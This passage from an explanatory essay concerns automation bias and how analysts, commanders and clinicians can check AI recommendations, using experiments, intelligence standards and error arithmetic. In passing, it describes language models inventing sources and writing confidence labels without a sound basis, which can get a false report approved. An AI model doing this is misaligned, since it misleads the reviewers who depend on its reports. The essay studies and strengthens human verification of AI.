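Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without poison gas, and there were none. The AI search got both wrong because it looked for a passage that seemed to fit the question. An analyst who asks a chatbot which items on a manifest could be nuclear components may risk the same kind of error.

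Soldiers with AI scored higher than those without it on every item but one, so they did better on at least one of the two traps and evidently didn't just copy the software. The experiment is too small to show how often they rejected wrong answers, and newer models may be better at indicating when the sources contain no answer.

In the tests, some of the software's settings also produced summaries that included too much general knowledge from the model's training data. A reader would assume that everything in a summary came from the article, and might cite the article for a fact it doesn't contain.

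#### Structured techniques and debiasing

Intelligence agencies have long taught analysts structured techniques to counter bias. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the Chinese ship, the list might include ordinary industrial machinery as well as nuclear components.

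In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the technique by comparing analysts who had just learned it with others from the same cohort who used no particular method. Both groups estimated probabilities for a problem with a known answer. The group using the technique was better at judging which information was useful, but its estimates were slightly less accurate.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, then averaged the analysts' answers. This cut the average error by 61 percent. But averaging would help little if the analysts had all read the same false report.

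Questioning the AI directly may work better. A dissertation experiment with 156 participants tested three methods on simulated military cyber-intelligence: asking hostile questions about the AI's answer, thinking up alternative scenarios, and using aids for reasoning about probability. Hostile questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with no method. It helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. The gain was unusually large, at about 1.3 times the spread of individual scores. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before agencies rely on the result.

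The same research included 50 exercises in which one team tried to deceive another. People and AI together detected 71 percent of the attacks, people alone 46 percent and AI alone 39 percent. If people and AI missed attacks independently, and an alarm from either counted, they would together detect 67 percent:

> 1 − (1 − 0.463)(1 − 0.385) ≈ 0.67

Most of the team's advantage could therefore come from having two detectors, without any skill in working together. Two detectors also usually raise more false alarms. Similarly, early studies found that training people to spot AI-generated images helped them detect fakes but not recognise real images as real.

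### What American standards require

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the US standards for intelligence analysis to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and uses all available sources. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

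ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must explain how uncertain their main judgements are and why, and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and conclusions. They must also consider alternative explanations.

The directive gives probability words fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. In the port example, counting one informant three times would change the official wording from "unlikely" to "almost certain".

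Analysts must also keep probability separate from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst might think it likely that a ship carries weapons but have low confidence because the only source is one intercepted call. A commander given this assessment might order a patrol boat to follow the ship but not to board it.

These rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because it can look like a source. It is better to treat it as a method. The sources on the ship's cargo were the manifest and the intercepted signals, and the chatbot was a way of drawing a conclusion from them. An analyst who cites the chatbot's answer as evidence hides how that conclusion was drawn, which is the step that most needs checking.

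*Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, from the US Air Force's Air University, examines whether language models can meet the standards. It notes that they can invent sources and give different outputs for the same input. Newer models invent sources less often, and an analyst can check whether a cited document exists. Checking that the document supports the conclusion is harder. A model can also easily write "likely" or "moderate confidence" without a sound basis for either, so a reviewer who looks only for the required wording could approve a false report.

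Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across 18 US agencies had a CIA AI tool that wrote annotated summaries of public information. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive quoted in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, wants analysts to experiment broadly with AI but to keep its unrefined output away from policymakers. In the ship case, commanders received something close to unrefined output.

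In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, but Schuler, citing CNN, reports that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The dissertation examined 30 government oversight documents, and only two explicitly addressed automation bias.

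Proposals from within the intelligence community in 2026 include marking which parts of a report came from AI, recording the prompts, and keeping logs for later audits. The labels would need to be specific, because if most reports soon involve AI, commanders will learn little from a note that an analyst "used AI". A note that a chatbot had inferred the cargo, and that nobody had checked its answer against the manifest, would have given commanders a reason to ask for the manifest before any aircraft took off.

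## Building a check that catches machine errors

An objection to a machine's recommendation should usually delay the action for a check rather than overrule the machine, because most objections to a good machine are mistaken. A commander who asks to see a ship's manifest, for example, delays the boarding until someone has read it, but doesn't declare the intelligence report false.

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether a vehicle is hostile, and 10 are wrong. A checker catches 70 percent of the wrong ones and objects to 5 percent of the correct ones. The checker therefore raises 7 valid objections and about 50 mistaken ones.

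| What an objection does | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No checker** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Reverses the recommendation** | 7 | About 50 | About 53 |
| **Triggers a second look that is always right** | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| **Triggers a second look that is right 90% of the time** | About 6 | About 5 | About 9 |

The same checker can multiply errors by five or remove most of them. If the second look is right less than about 88 percent of the time, more errors remain than with no checker. A colleague who rereads the same material may not be that accurate on disputed cases, so the second look should bring in new evidence.

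When an objection leads only to a second look, the checker should also object more readily. Suppose a more suspicious checker catches 90 percent of the wrong recommendations but objects to 15 percent of the sound ones. If the second look is reliable, 1 error remains, but the number of second looks rises from about 57 to about 158. At ten minutes each, that is about eight hours of extra work for each additional error prevented, which is worthwhile if the error is a strike on a school.

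Someone should also review objections together. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. The system's defenders preferred to believe that hundreds of them were thieves. Together, hundreds of similar complaints about missing money were strong evidence of a software fault, even though each complaint was weak evidence by itself.

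### Answering before seeing the recommendation

A checker who sees the machine's answer first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. The checker can instead record an answer before seeing the machine's, so that any disagreement automatically triggers a second look. If the machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and the checker alone is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the machine is right, this catches 8 of the 10 errors but also prompts 198 needless second looks.

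*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for accountants that follows this order. The software hides the AI's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or entrenches a wrong first answer.

People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still accept bad advice or reject good advice. The pathologists who gave up 38 correct judgements after wrong AI advice had all answered before seeing it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants judged images and could revise an answer only if an AI disagreed with it. Some rejected the AI's recommendation in favour of a worse answer of their own.

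Answering before seeing the software's answer can also take too long. People in the Air Force's DASH 3 trial needed about 19 minutes to write a plan, so a battle manager can't write one before reading each plan the software produces. The manager could instead answer a smaller question first, such as how much fuel a certain tanker will have at midnight.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for asking people smaller questions. It examined 122 problems on which an AI had low confidence, of which the AI got only 46 right. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate on those 46 problems but not meaningfully more accurate on the other 76. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answers.

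### Pauses and reasons

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

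Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in their effects, so the table combines them.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Meals where the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |

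When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled people's accuracy, though they were even more accurate without the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent.

That trade-off would be bad with a very reliable machine. If the AI were wrong on only 1 percent of meals and forcing had the same effects, overall accuracy would fall by nearly 5 percentage points. Forcing therefore makes more sense in cases that a referral rule has already marked as doubtful, or where an objection leads only to a second review.

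People also tended to resist wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a manager who chooses the design staff prefer may pick one that catches fewer errors. On the full task, forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort the most. On finding the ingredient alone, it helped others almost as much.

There is less evidence for asking people to give a reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the meal experiment showed that people rely less on an AI if they must consider why it might be wrong, but none of the experiment's three designs asked them to do that. The cyber-intelligence experiment, in which hostile questions about the AI's answer raised accuracy, is better evidence.

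If a form asks for a reason only when the checker objects, a tired checker has a motive to accept everything. Asking for a short reason either way avoids this, but staff may soon start pasting the same sentence each time. Jovchevski and colleagues propose showing people "defeaters", a philosopher's term for facts that undermine a conclusion. An example is "The newest image of this building is nine years old." Unlike a 30-second pause, a defeater gives the checker something specific to investigate.

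### Explanations

Designers often hope that an explanation will reveal when a machine is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beer or books were positive and answering law-school admission questions. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other.

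On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, people reached 88 percent. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5 percent better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and seeing such obvious mistakes may have taught them to be careful.

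Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations help only if they make checking easier. They ran five experiments with 731 people in which an AI suggested the exit from a maze. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

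The highlighted route reduced reliance on wrong answers in the largest mazes, but not in the small or medium ones. The largest were 50-by-50 grids, where solving the maze without help took much more effort than following the line. Written directions such as "left, left, up" were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. People also followed fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

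These results are encouraging, but the maze explanations had an unusual advantage because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer without showing any such flaw. An air-planning program could come closer to the maze explanations by showing how much fuel each aircraft has left after every leg of its route. A negative number would be easy to spot, but the display wouldn't reveal a fuel leak that the software had no data on.

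More recent work suggests showing people the evidence but not the machine's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check factual claims in sentences written by Google's Gemini. A fact-checking AI was more accurate than the typical person overall, but less accurate on 280 sentences where its confidence was low.

On those 280 sentences, search results and quotations from websites raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0 percent with this evidence and 61.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 86 percent when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than they did alone.

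The advantage of showing only evidence didn't last. In a later round, the group of raters had more practice and was more accurate without help, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A design that helps new checkers may harm experienced ones, so an organisation should retest its design as staff improve.

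### The cost of checking

Even a quick check is useless if people don't make it. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed how often the medical students in the prescribing experiment described earlier looked up drugs. The prescribing software had a built-in drug reference, and one drug in each case was dangerous for the patient.

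Without automated alerts, 47 percent of the students looked up the dangerous drug. When the alerts missed it and flagged a safe drug instead, only 15 percent did. Students given these faulty alerts missed the danger in 83 percent of cases when they hadn't looked up the drug and in 46 percent when they had.

Faulty alerts raised the overall miss rate from 47 to 77 percent. If students had looked up the dangerous drug as often as they did without alerts, and the miss rates for those who looked and those who didn't had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 65 percent. Reduced checking therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 30 points, or less if the students who checked were already more careful. Some students opened the right page and still missed the warning, so a log of opened pages doesn't prove that anyone checked properly.

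In an earlier analysis of the experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) counted 320 prescribing errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with faulty ones. On these figures, alerts would still reduce errors overall if they were correct in more than about 60 percent of cases.

Giving students eight drugs to prescribe instead of three didn't make them less likely to look up the dangerous one. A longer list doesn't make any single drug harder to look up, so this result can still be consistent with a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*, which linked automation bias to tasks that are hard to verify. Simplifying each check may be more useful than shortening the list.

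For a target, the software could open the newest satellite image beside the old one so the checker doesn't have to search for it. Even then, people may not check if they never see their colleagues doing so. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated people who copy one another's habits. Making verification easier didn't prevent widespread over-reliance, but making it visible to others did. The result depends on the model's assumptions about copying, but a team could easily try making checks visible by showing who checked each recommendation and what they checked it against.

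### Evidence the machine didn't use

Suppose 6 of the software's 10 errors come from outdated records and 4 from bad calculations. A checker who sees only the same records can't catch the first 6, and will find about 3 of the other 4 if they catch 70 percent of them. A checker with recent images and radio reports can catch both kinds, and at the same rate will find 7 of the 10. Central Command's new AI reviews of targets should help most when they use information from outside the old database.

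Adding a second person often helps less than managers expect. In the flight simulation that Skitka describes, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events (31 percent) that the automated aid did not announce, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. If two people each missed 31 percent of events independently, a pair would miss only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six. But both students in a pair watched the same screen, and the aid's failure to announce an event could mislead both.

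Having several people work separately can make a check more accurate. In the fact-checking study, individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time across all the sentences, and a majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6 percent of the time. Five people with the same individual accuracy would reach about 90 percent by majority vote if their errors were independent. But people who work separately can still make the same error if they find the same misleading website.

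A second machine can have the same problem. Suppose two programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 10.

| | Independent errors | 8 of the 10 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| **First program's errors that the second disagrees with** | 9.9 | 2 |
| **Right answers that the second disagrees with** | 9.9 | 2 |
| **Errors that neither program reveals** | 0.1 | 8 |
| **Agreement between the programs** | 98% | 99.6% |

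The programs that share errors miss 8 errors, while the independent pair misses almost none. A manager might still mistake the first pair for the safer one, because its programs agree more often. High agreement is reassuring only if tests on cases with known answers show that the programs make different mistakes.

Two programs are likely to share errors if they have similar training data or read the same database. The fact-checking study also had the same AI argue both sides, and raters did no better than they did alone. By contrast, physicians in an earlier trial did better when they saw signals that drew on three other language models. Using different models may therefore help, but adding more of them won't reveal a leak that nobody has reported.

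### Seeded errors

An organisation usually can't count the errors its checkers miss, because nobody noticed them. One way to estimate the number is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases. Airport security software does this by adding an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and telling the screener afterwards that the threat was artificial.

Suppose a checker catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated hit rate is 80 percent, but the checker may have been lucky or unlucky. Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent interval for the true rate:

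> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of seeded errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval is about 67 to 89 percent. Catching 160 of 200 seeded errors would narrow it to about 74 to 85 percent.

The hit rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the checker missed. If the same checker caught 28 real errors, the software probably made about 35, so the checker missed about 7. The ends of the interval give a range of 4 to 14 missed errors.

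A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. Skitka's experiments were in effect seeded-error tests, with six wrong instructions for each student. In the first experiment, 23 percent of the students with the aid followed all six and only one student followed none, so people probably differ a good deal. But for a student who resisted three of the six, the interval for the true rate of resisting wrong instructions runs from 19 to 81 percent.

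These calculations assume that seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose a checker catches 95 percent of arithmetic mistakes but only 20 percent of outdated records. If all the seeded errors are arithmetic mistakes, the test will give a hit rate of about 95 percent. But if 80 in every 100 real errors are outdated records and the other 20 are arithmetic mistakes, the checker catches only 35 percent of real errors. Seeding a test with mistakes from past audits and accidents makes it more realistic, though it still leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has discovered.

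Seeded errors can also make checkers more alert than usual, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. Adding 50 seeded errors to a batch of 1,000 recommendations with 10 real errors raises the error rate from 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. Spreading the 50 over 10,000 recommendations with the same rate of real errors raises it only to about 1.5 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a similar warning about the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions were common.

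An airport may add artificial threats permanently to keep its checkers more alert. The measured hit rate then applies only while the airport continues to add them. Checkers may also learn to recognise the artificial cases, for instance by an odd file name, and catch them without getting better at finding real errors.

A test should also include recommendations known to be sound, to measure false alarms. A fake target must never reach a pilot, even if the checker approves it. To prevent a repeat of NORAD's 1979 false alarm, a separate control should remove every seeded case before anyone can act on it.

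### What training can do

In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about automation bias helped them resist the machine's wrong instructions but did not help them notice events it failed to announce. Training in the task itself may help more. The West Point cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were skilled at recognising aircraft, and after practice the fact-checkers became more accurate when working without help.

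People who use a machine that works well can learn to stop watching it. Kahn and colleagues report that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016 and became so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In 2023 Tesla updated two million cars with changes that included more prominent alerts, but drivers received only an optional written summary and no training. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot had ignored several alerts.

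Letting people see the machine fail during training seems to help. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people used a decision aid in a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small and doesn't show how long the effect would last with a machine that rarely fails.

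Too many failures in training could also make people reject good advice. Trainees need to see the machine succeed as often as it usually does and learn which situations tend to produce errors. An instructor might show a battle manager ten plans based on outdated fuel figures, then mix a few more flawed plans into hundreds of sound ones.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. A seeded-error test could be part of such a standard, but a single pass mark would misclassify many people. If passing requires catching 40 of 50 errors, someone who catches 80 percent in the long run will fail about four times in ten, and someone who catches 70 percent will pass about 8 percent of the time.
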